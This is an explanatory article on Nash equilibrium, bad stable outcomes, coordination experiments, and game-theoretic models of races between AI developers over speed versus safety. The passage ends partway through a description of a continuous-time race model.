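# Nash equilibrium and the analysis of races, traps and stable bad outcomes

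## What is a Nash equilibrium, and how can everyone be worse off in one?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The American mathematician John Nash introduced the concept in 1950 as a graduate student at Princeton, and shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics for it. Economists apply it to auctions and price wars, political scientists to arms control, and biologists to animal behaviour. An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome that was open to them. This is why the concept comes up so often in accounts of arms races, environmental damage and other situations that last although nobody involved likes them.

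### The definition and the existence theorem

A game is a description of a situation that lists the players, what each of them can do, and how each ranks the outcomes. A player may be a person, a firm or a government. A strategy is a player's complete plan of action, which in the simplest games is a single choice. A player's payoff from an outcome is a number, which is higher for outcomes the player prefers. Payoffs can reflect anything the player cares about, including money and the welfare of strangers. A player's best reply is the strategy that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do.

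Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, a paper barely a page long, built the definition on the idea of one combination of strategies "countering" another. Take any combination, one strategy per player. A second combination counters it if each strategy in the second earns its player the highest payoff obtainable against what the others do in the first. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself, so that every strategy in it is a best reply to the rest. In symbols, write $s_i^*$ for player *i*'s strategy in the combination, $s_{-i}^*$ for everybody else's, and $u_i$ for *i*'s payoff. The combination is a Nash equilibrium if

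$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every player *i* and every alternative strategy $s_i$. Only one player's strategy differs between the two sides, and a good deal follows from that. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer a plainer version, an "announcement test": if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider.

Some games have no equilibrium in definite choices. Suppose a tax inspector decides whether to audit and a taxpayer decides whether to cheat. If the inspector always audits, the taxpayer reports honestly and the audits are wasted effort. If the inspector never audits, the taxpayer cheats, and the inspector would then do better to audit. For every pair of choices, one of the two players would gain by switching. Letting the players randomise solves this problem. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities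 over a player's definite choices (the "pure" strategies), and its payoff is the average the player can expect from it.

Once players may mix, an equilibrium always exists in a game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of the field, had a result of this kind for two players whose gains and losses cancel out. Nash dropped both restrictions. The proof in Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, treats every possible combination of mixed strategies as a point in a space and defines a rule for moving the points. For each player, the rule shifts probability towards any pure strategy that would pay more than the player's present mix, and it changes nothing if there is no such strategy. Small changes in the starting point make only small changes in where it lands. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology,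 guarantees that a continuous rule of this sort, sending a closed and bounded shape without dents or holes into itself, leaves at least one point where it was. A point that stays put is a combination in which no player has anything better to switch to. (The 1950 paper had used a relative of Brouwer's theorem, due to Shizuo Kakutani, which applies directly to sets of best replies.)

The theorem does not promise that there is only one equilibrium, or that the players will like it.

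### Two games between developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, are building the same kind of AI system. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, either to be careful and test at length before release or to go fast. The table below gives the payoffs in the first version of the game, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
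| **A fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies are careful, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by going fast, so this is not an equilibrium. If only one is fast, the careful one can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by going fast too, so this is not an equilibrium either. If both are fast, a company that switched to careful would drop from 1 to 0, so neither switches. Choosing at random doesn't add another equilibrium, because fast gives a higher payoff than careful whatever the other company does, and any chance of choosing careful therefore lowers a company's expected payoff. In the only equilibrium, both companies are fast and each gets 1, although both would prefer the outcome in which both are careful and each gets 3.

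This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The exact payoffs do not matter as long as each player ranks defecting alone first, then joint cooperation, then joint defection, and cooperating alone last. At the 1994 Nobel seminar, Harold Kuhn credited the invention to Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, who needed an example for a talk to psychologists at Stanford (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor tempts two separated prisoners to confess.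 Nash's own work from that year includes a game with this structure among its examples, but he gave it no special attention.

Now change the payoffs.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both companies are careful, neither has a reason to switch, because going fast would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. The same is true if both are fast, because becoming careful would lower a company's payoff from 2 to 0. If one is fast and the other careful, each would gain by switching alone, because the fast company would get 4 instead of 3 and the careful one 2 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, and each company gets 4 when both are careful but only 2 when both are fast.

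There is a third equilibrium between these two, in which each company chooses at random. Say that B is careful with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is then 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from going fast. The two are equal when *p* = 2/3. If each company is careful with probability 2/3, neither can do better by changing its own probabilities, and each expects about 2.67. This equilibrium is unstable, since the slightest rise in B's probability makes being careful the better choice for A, and the slightest fall makes it the worse one. The 2/3 figure is more useful as a threshold, because a company should be careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two in three. If it puts that chance at 60 per cent, the rival is more likely than not to be careful, but going fast still has the higher expected payoff, 2.6 against 2.4.

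Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about hunters who must work together to catch a deer but can each catch a hare alone. As Skyrms (2001) explains in *The Stag Hunt*, a player who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma chooses less over more, whereas the rational choice in a stag hunt depends on what the player believes the other will do. In the purest version, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Here, going fast has a slightly higher payoff against a careful rival than against a fast one. Skyrms also counts this variation as a stag hunt because it has the same tension between risk and mutual benefit.

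### Two kinds of bad equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is called bad here if some other possible outcome is better for every player. Both tables have a bad equilibrium in the lower right-hand corner. Someone who saw only two companies rushing and regretting it could not tell which table described them, although the two cases have quite different remedies.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the bad equilibrium is the only one. Trust does not help, because even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would go fast to get 5 rather than 3. Promises do not help either, unless breaking them is penalized. Holt and Roth describe a market that seems to have been stuck in this way. American federal appeals judges each tried to hire law clerks just before their competitors did, and they ended up making offers two years ahead, based on first-year grades alone. The judges then tried a moratorium on hiring.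 Holt and Roth, writing soon after it ended, predicted that it would not be enough, since a pause does not reduce the advantage of moving early. The payoffs have to change. In the first table, a fine of 3 on any company that goes fast would be enough. Going fast would then yield 2 against a careful rival and −2 against a fast one, while being careful would still yield 3 and 0, so being careful would be the best reply to either choice.

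The stag hunt already has a better equilibrium, and nobody needs a fine to stay in it. The hunters can reach it through a change in expectations alone, provided both change theirs enough. This is easier than changing the payoffs, but it isn't trivial. Skyrms points out that each hare hunter must change her beliefs about what the other will do, and that rational choice theory offers little explanation of how or why this would happen.

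The difference between the two tables is whether going fast against a careful rival gives a higher payoff than being careful together. It does in the first table (5 against 3) but not in the second (3 against 4). Many disagreements about whether a real competition is a trap or a failure of trust are about that comparison, which can depend on mundane arrangements. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, imagines two men in a rowboat with dinner waiting across the lake. If each has a pair of oars, each will row whatever the other does. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone sends the boat in circles, so they are in a stag hunt.

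Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can also change the payoffs enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, while mutual defection remains one. Skyrms gives an example in which each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Each player can either always defect or cooperate until the other defects and then defect in every later round. Two players who follow the second plan expect a total of 7.5 each. A player who always defects against someone following that plan expects only 7, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But two players who always defect expect 5 each, and switching to the second plan would leave either of them with an expected total of 4, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a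 stag hunt, in which the players still need a reason to trust each other.

### Why expect an equilibrium at all?

Nothing so far shows that real players will end up in an equilibrium. By definition, no player in an equilibrium can gain by changing strategy alone, but the definition doesn't explain how players reach one. In his doctoral thesis, *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) gave two reasons to expect that they would. According to Kuhn, neither reason appears in anything else Nash published.

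One reason to expect a Nash equilibrium is that players might reason their way to it. Nash required that a rational prediction of behaviour in a game played only once be unique, that the players be able to work it out, and that knowing it not lead any of them to act against it. A prediction that was not an equilibrium would fail the last requirement, because at least one player, on learning it, would do something else. He called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation", and later work has shown how much it assumes. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) proved that two players' beliefs form an equilibrium if each player knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. The last condition is hard to meet when rivals keep secrets from each other.

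The other weak point is the assumption that a game has only one equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma does have only one, and the reasoning is very easy because each player need only know their own payoffs. The stag hunt has several, so its players need some further way of choosing among them.

Nash's other reason, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation, assumes that players do hardly any reasoning. Each role in the game has a large population, from which players are repeatedly drawn at random to play each other. They don't need to understand the game. They learn from experience which strategies tend to have lower payoffs, and drop them. If the share of people using each strategy settles down, the strategies still in use must all be best replies to the prevailing mix, which is the condition for an equilibrium. Under this interpretation, a mixed strategy describes the share of the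 population using each strategy, so no individual has to choose at random. The mixed strategy in the second table, for example, describes a population in which two thirds are careful.

At the Nobel seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull added the qualification that a population can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium if people only copy strategies they see around them. This can happen because nobody is using the better strategy, so nobody can imitate it. However, any state that survives small disturbances is a Nash equilibrium. In his thesis, Nash expected only an approximate equilibrium, since information is imperfect and the shares of people using each strategy never quite settle. He also remarked that in economics or international politics, a group of interests may be playing such a game without being aware of it.

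A contest between a few developers, played once for very large stakes, does not fit either account well. The developers have no population to learn from, and they know much less about each other than the first argument requires.

### What the definition leaves out

A Nash equilibrium need not be fair. Nash studied a bargaining game in which two people state their demands at the same time, and each gets what they asked for if the demands are compatible and nothing otherwise. If they have 100 to divide, demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium, but so are demands of 99 and 1, because the person asking for 1 would get nothing if they asked for more.

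The concept of Nash equilibrium also leaves out total welfare. The thesis notes that multiplying a player's payoffs by any positive number leaves the equilibria unchanged, so the payoffs of different players have no common unit, and adding them up is meaningless without a further assumption. It is therefore convenient to define a bad equilibrium as one that is worse for *every* player, which requires no adding up. But "every player" covers only those in the game. Firms that undercut each other until prices fall to cost are in a bad equilibrium from their own point of view, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. People who bear the risks of a technology without having any say in its development are also outside the game, and an outcome that suits all the players may be terrible for them.

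Lastly, the definition considers only one player changing strategy at a time. In the first table, two fast companies would each go from 1 to 3 if both turned careful, but both being fast is still an equilibrium because neither gains by turning careful alone. Nash assumed that players act without collaborating or communicating, and he distinguished this case from "cooperative" games, where an umpire enforces whatever the players agree. Holt and Roth describe a tendency in later work to remove this distinction by including the umpire in the game. Courts, inspectors and penalties then help determine the payoffs, and an agreement to be careful lasts only if keeping it is each player's best reply.

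## Which equilibrium, if any, do people reach?

In a game with several equilibria, such as the stag hunt, a theory of behaviour must also explain which one the players reach. Some economists have suggested ruling out any equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, objects that this would keep economists from recognising cases in which people are stuck in a bad equilibrium.

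### Focal points and risk dominance

The American economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that players settle on whatever stands out. He asked his students when and where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Any other time and place would have worked just as well if both people chose it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. Custom, precedent or a public announcement can create one.

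Myerson uses a stag hunt with the same two-in-three threshold as the developers' game to show how much can depend on a focal point. He imagines two islands where people meet in pairs each day and are either friendly or aggressive. On one island everyone expects friendliness, and each person gets 50 a day. On the other everyone expects aggression and gets 20, and anyone who is friendly to an aggressive partner gets 0. The islanders are equally rational and have the same opportunities, so the second island is poorer only because of what its people expect of each other.

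Focal points work less well when the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that people often coordinated on a conspicuous label when the payoffs were equal. When the payoffs differed even slightly between the players, the labels lost much of their effect and many pairs failed to match. This is a serious limitation for rivals negotiating over safety rules, because they will rarely find every possible rule equally good for both of them.

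John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel Prize with Nash, looked for a way to choose an equilibrium from the payoffs alone. One of their tests is risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer for players who are unsure of each other. Suppose each developer in the stag hunt thinks the other is equally likely to be careful or fast. The expected payoff is then 2 from being careful (the average of 4 and 0) and 2.5 from going fast (the average of 3 and 2). The equilibrium in which both are fast is therefore risk-dominant, although both developers would prefer the one in which both are careful. The 2/3 threshold gives the same result, since going fast is better whenever the chance that the rival will also be fast exceeds 1/3. If the payoff from being careful together rose from 4 to 6, the threshold for being careful would fall to 0.4, and the better equilibrium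 would also be the safer one.

In their 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten ranked risk dominance second. They held that if one equilibrium was better for everybody, rational players would choose it, so their theory selected careful play in the stag hunt. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and put risk dominance first. Schelling had objected to the whole project much earlier, arguing that any theorist's rule for choosing an equilibrium would be self-enforcing if everyone accepted it.

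### Empty threats and small mistakes

Some equilibria are implausible for a different reason. Suppose company A has a market to itself and company B is deciding whether to enter. If B stays out, A gets 4 and B gets 0. If B enters, A can either share the market, so that each gets 2, or start a price war, in which each loses 1. A announces that it will start a price war if B enters, and B stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium because B would lose 1 by entering, and A cannot gain by changing a plan it never has to carry out.

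But if B did enter, A would get 2 by sharing the market and lose 1 by carrying out its threat, so it would share, which makes the threat empty. A subgame perfect equilibrium, which Selten introduced in 1965, must remain an equilibrium from every point in the game, including points that the players never reach. In this game, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for B to enter and A to share.

Selten's 1975 concept of trembling-hand perfect equilibrium assumes a small chance that any player will choose any strategy by mistake. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if its strategies remain best replies to some pattern of mistakes as the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero.

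Conditions like these, which rule out some Nash equilibria as implausible, are called refinements. They do not rule out either pure equilibrium in the stag hunt, because a company that deviated from either one on its own would lose, even allowing for a tiny chance of a mistake by its rival. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, observes that the usual refinements mainly test whether players would want to follow an equilibrium they already expect. Several equilibria in a coordination game pass this test.

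### Repeated play

In Skyrms's example, repetition made cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma. How patient the players must be for this to happen depends on the payoffs, and repetition also adds many other equilibria. Suppose the two developers play their prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with no fixed end, and each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players. It can also include the chance that there will be a next round.

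Each company follows the same plan as Skyrms's cooperators, being careful until the other goes fast and then going fast forever. A company that sticks to this plan gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A company that breaks it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Keeping to the plan is a best reply if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Going fast gains a company 2 now and loses it 2 in each later round, and the later losses outweigh the gain if the company is patient enough. The threat is credible because if one company is going to be fast forever, the other's best reply is to be fast too.

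The companies can sustain many other arrangements in the same way. For instance, they could agree that both will be careful except in every fourth round, when A alone may go fast. A would average 3.5 per round and B only 2.25, but B would still do better than the 1 it would get if the arrangement collapsed. If both are patient enough, this too is an equilibrium. The general result, called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than they could secure if the others acted to minimize that player's payoff.

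The basic version of the theorem assumes that each player can see what the others did, since nobody can punish a betrayal they don't notice. It also assumes that there is no known last round. If there were one, both companies would go fast in it whatever had happened before. Neither would then have anything to lose by going fast in the round before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

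### What people do in the laboratory

In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known experiments on how groups choose among equilibria. As Crawford describes the design, each student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without communicating. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the *lowest* effort anyone in the group had chosen, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. All seven outcomes in which everyone chooses the same effort are equilibria, and everyone prefers the one at 7.

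After each round the experimenters announced the lowest choice. Efforts varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds 72 per cent of students had reached the lowest effort, and it was the most common choice in the tenth round of every session. The experimenters then made effort free for some groups, and by the fifth round 96 per cent were choosing 7, the highest effort. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent were down to 1 within five rounds, even though the students evidently understood the game and had just seen nearly everybody choose 7.

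Pairs behaved differently under the same payoffs. When students kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but there was no clear trend when partners changed every round.

To see why group size matters so much, suppose the only choices are 7 and 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is at least one half. With a single partner, a player must be at least 50 per cent confident that the partner will choose 7. In a group of 16 whose members choose independently, the player must be more than 95 per cent confident in each of the other 15. At 90 per cent confidence in each, the chance that all 15 will choose 7 is only about one in five.

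*When and Why?*, a survey of this literature by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), reports that other researchers have found the same decline many times, including in groups as small as six. It nevertheless concludes that failure to reach the better equilibrium is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups did better when the best equilibrium paid more or effort cost less, and there were signs that longer games helped too. In a two-player stag hunt that paid 1,000 for joint cooperation and a guaranteed 800 for playing safe, failure was widespread without communication. It remained significant when one player could send a message, and disappeared when both could. The original experiments combined a large group, a rule that let one person spoil the result for everyone, and no communication, so it's reasonable to treat them as evidence about situations with those features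 rather than about coordination in general.

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested the theory with pairs of games that people played only once. In one version of each game, behaviour matched the equilibrium prediction. In the other, they changed the payoffs, and behaviour differed greatly from the prediction.

One example is the "traveller's dilemma". Two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents, and both receive the lower of the two claims. The player with the lower claim also gets a bonus, which comes out of the other player's payment. Each player does best by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. With a bonus of 180 cents, about four in five people did so. With a bonus of 5 cents, the equilibrium is the same, but about four in five claimed 300.

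Another of their games was a two-person version of the effort experiment, with efforts from 110 to 170. Any common effort is an equilibrium whether a unit of effort costs 0.1 or 0.9. Players coordinated well on 170 at the low cost, but at the high cost they chose 110 about half the time. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) explains the switch by the largest regret each choice could bring, which is the most a player could lose by not choosing the best reply. At the high cost, this is 54 for choosing 170 and 6 for choosing 110. At the low cost, the two figures are reversed.

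### Models that allow for error

These results have led economists to use models in which players reason only a few steps ahead or make mistakes. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, often at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. The standard illustration is a contest to guess two thirds of the average of everyone's guesses, from 0 to 100. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran this contest in the 1990s, many first guesses were close to 33 or 22.

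The same reasoning fits both versions of the traveller's dilemma. Against someone who claims at random, the best claim is 180 cents if the bonus is 180 cents, but about 290 if the bonus is 5. In the developers' stag hunt, the best reply to a rival who chooses at random is to go fast, so players at level 1 and above all go fast. The model therefore predicts the risk-dominant equilibrium without requiring anyone to reason very far.

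Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, keeps the idea that players have correct expectations about each other but drops the assumption that they always choose a best reply. Better choices are only more likely, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the most common version, a player chooses strategy *a* with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}},$$

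where *u* is the expected payoff given how often the others make mistakes, and the sum covers all the player's strategies. When λ is 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows, mistakes disappear and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt with λ = 1, only one equilibrium of this kind remains, in which each company is careful about 20 per cent of the time. A moderate amount of error is enough to eliminate the good equilibrium.

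Both models describe the laboratory results better than Nash equilibrium does, but they can also be adjusted more to fit those results. The analyst has to assume what level-0 players do, or estimate λ from earlier behaviour, and an assumption or estimate that suits students playing for a few dollars is unlikely to apply unchanged to companies or governments.

### Can players find an equilibrium?

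Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but gives no quick way to find it. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that the general problem is as hard as computing the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon showed that this is true even with two players. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve every such problem quickly. The difficulty arises in games with very many strategies, not in two-by-two tables, which are easy to solve by hand. A real competition may have far more options than any table that represents it.

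Trial and error does not always lead players to an equilibrium either. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave an example of a game in which two players who always choose the best reply to each other's average past behaviour cycle forever. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved more broadly that no smooth, deterministic learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if players adjust to what the others do without knowing the others' payoffs.

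These results concern the worst cases, but in many simpler games people get close to an equilibrium with practice. Guesses in Nagel's contest fell towards 0 as people repeated it. In a second set of experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, where earnings depended on the group's *median* effort, almost every group settled completely on an equilibrium within ten rounds. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* describes it as well established that people reach the equilibrium that is best for everyone when their interests do not conflict.

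That is too strong as a general rule, since the large groups in the minimum-effort experiments had no conflict of interest either. Practice brought most of their members to an equilibrium, but it was the worst of the seven. In the median experiments, the groups settled on whatever outcome their first round produced. Experience can make behaviour more predictable without improving the outcome. Learning also requires repeated play with clear feedback, so people who play only once can't learn from their mistakes. People also have little reason to avoid a mistake that costs only 5 cents.

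## Do models of an AI race predict a race to the bottom?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known model of a race to build very powerful AI. They wanted to know when competition between AI teams would become a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers a standard in response to the others until everyone's standard is low.

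### One choice between speed and safety

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

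A team's payoff is 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e*, for enmity, is 0 for teams that don't mind who wins and 1 for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams gain less by taking risks when μ is large, because capability then mostly decides the race. When μ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by taking more risks.

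Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, because with probability *s* it gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The team therefore gains ε*se*/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

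$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety.

If five teams with enmity *e* = 1 and μ = 2 are all completely safe, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 gains 0.005 from the extra chance of winning and loses 0.002 from the extra risk. Every team has this incentive, so they all keep lowering their safety until it reaches 0.4, where the gain and loss from a further cut of 0.01 are both 0.002. The chance of disaster is then 60 per cent. This is a bad equilibrium, because each team expects a payoff of 0.08 instead of the 0.2 it could expect if all stayed completely safe. With only two teams, the loss from the first cut would equal the gain, and both stay completely safe. Reducing enmity also lowers the risk. With five teams, it falls from 60 to 20 per cent if *e* is 0.5.

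### Why information makes this race more dangerous

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', its equilibrium safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins with a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster when *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
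|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If every team turns out to be weak, the winner will have taken few precautions. Public information has a different effect, because the strongest team can see how close its nearest rival is. To overtake a leader that is ahead by Δ, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. When *e* = 1, the second team gets nothing from losing, so it will do this if it can keep any safety. The leader can prevent this only by setting its own safety no higher than Δ. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 therefore runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster.

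In this model it is always safest for teams to have no information, but public information is not always worse than private information. With two teams and both *e* and μ at 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 50 per cent with no information, 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability.

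The results depend on strong assumptions. Teams choose their safety once and cannot react to each other. Their capabilities are fixed. Only the winner's safety matters, so a careless loser does no harm. Stopping is not an option, because somebody always builds the system. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead lets firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In its model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of reaching their goal is negative.

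### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Commentators often describe the competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma. A typical article, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026), uses the term because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That is equally true of a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a developer would still race if it were sure that its rivals would not.

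*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 exchange in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." If he meant it, he is in a stag hunt. But saying so in public carries no penalty, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to give the same answer.

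Some formal models assume a prisoner's dilemma instead of deriving it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. More capability is therefore better for a country whatever its rival does, and the payoff leaves out the chance of a disaster.

Papenhausen (2026), in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, includes that chance. Each of two players either builds a superintelligent AI or pauses. Winning is worth *W*, losing costs *W*, and doom, which means that the winner loses control of its AI, costs both players *D*. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win. Let *p* be the chance that the winner's AI causes doom. A player who builds alone expects (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so pausing together is an equilibrium if this is no more than 0, which means that

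$$p \ge \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the probability of doom is below a threshold, and a stag hunt if it is above. The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen argues that an agreement not to build is therefore feasible, and notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more.

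However, both players building remains an equilibrium above and below the threshold, because a player who pauses while the other builds faces the same risk of doom and is certain to lose the race. The next table shows a player's expected payoffs when *W* = 1 and *D* = 9. Pausing is the better choice only if the player is confident enough that the other will also pause, and the last column shows the confidence required.

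| Chance of doom | Both pause | Build alone | Pause alone | Both build | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 | No amount is enough |
| **15%** | 0 | −0.5 | −2.2 | −1.35 | 63% |
| **20%** | 0 | −1 | −2.6 | −1.8 | 44% |

At exactly 10 per cent, a player would have to be certain that the other would pause. Pausing becomes risk-dominant (the better choice if the other player is equally likely to pause or race) only when *p* is above 2*W*/(*D* + 2*W*), which is about 18 per cent here. Between 10 and 18 per cent, a joint pause is possible but fragile, because each player must think the other is more likely to pause than to race.

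The cost of losing also affects how dangerous it is to trust the other player. As Papenhausen points out, it doesn't affect the 10 per cent threshold, because a player choosing between building alone and a joint pause loses in neither case. But if losing the race were as bad as doom, pausing would be risk-dominant only above 40 per cent. Someone who greatly fears a rival's victory can therefore accept that the game is a stag hunt and still have good reason to race.

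One reader replied to the post that the gain from winning might equal or exceed the loss from doom. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, for example, may see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. If *W* equals *D*, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Players may also believe that the risk is lower, and one such player is enough to prevent a pause. If one player puts the chance of doom at 5 per cent and the other at 15, the first will build whatever the second does, and the second's best reply is to build too, even if its higher estimate is correct.

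Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion about states, which they say face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it would also risk war between great powers and loss of control, and that states that want to survive should fear both. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish player.

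A lead can also change the game. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and vary the size of one state's lead over another. Depending on the lead and the cost of losing control, both states race, both pause, or they face a stag hunt. In a fourth case, the leading state prefers to pause but the one behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Trust would not help the leader in that case, since its rival prefers to race.

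### A race in which rivals can respond

A real race lasts years, and developers can speed up or slow down along the way. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at any time. Progress in safety raises a threshold for safe capability at a constant speed *g*, less than 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. If either firm passes it, both face a hazard, a chance of disaster per unit of time, which may grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's does.

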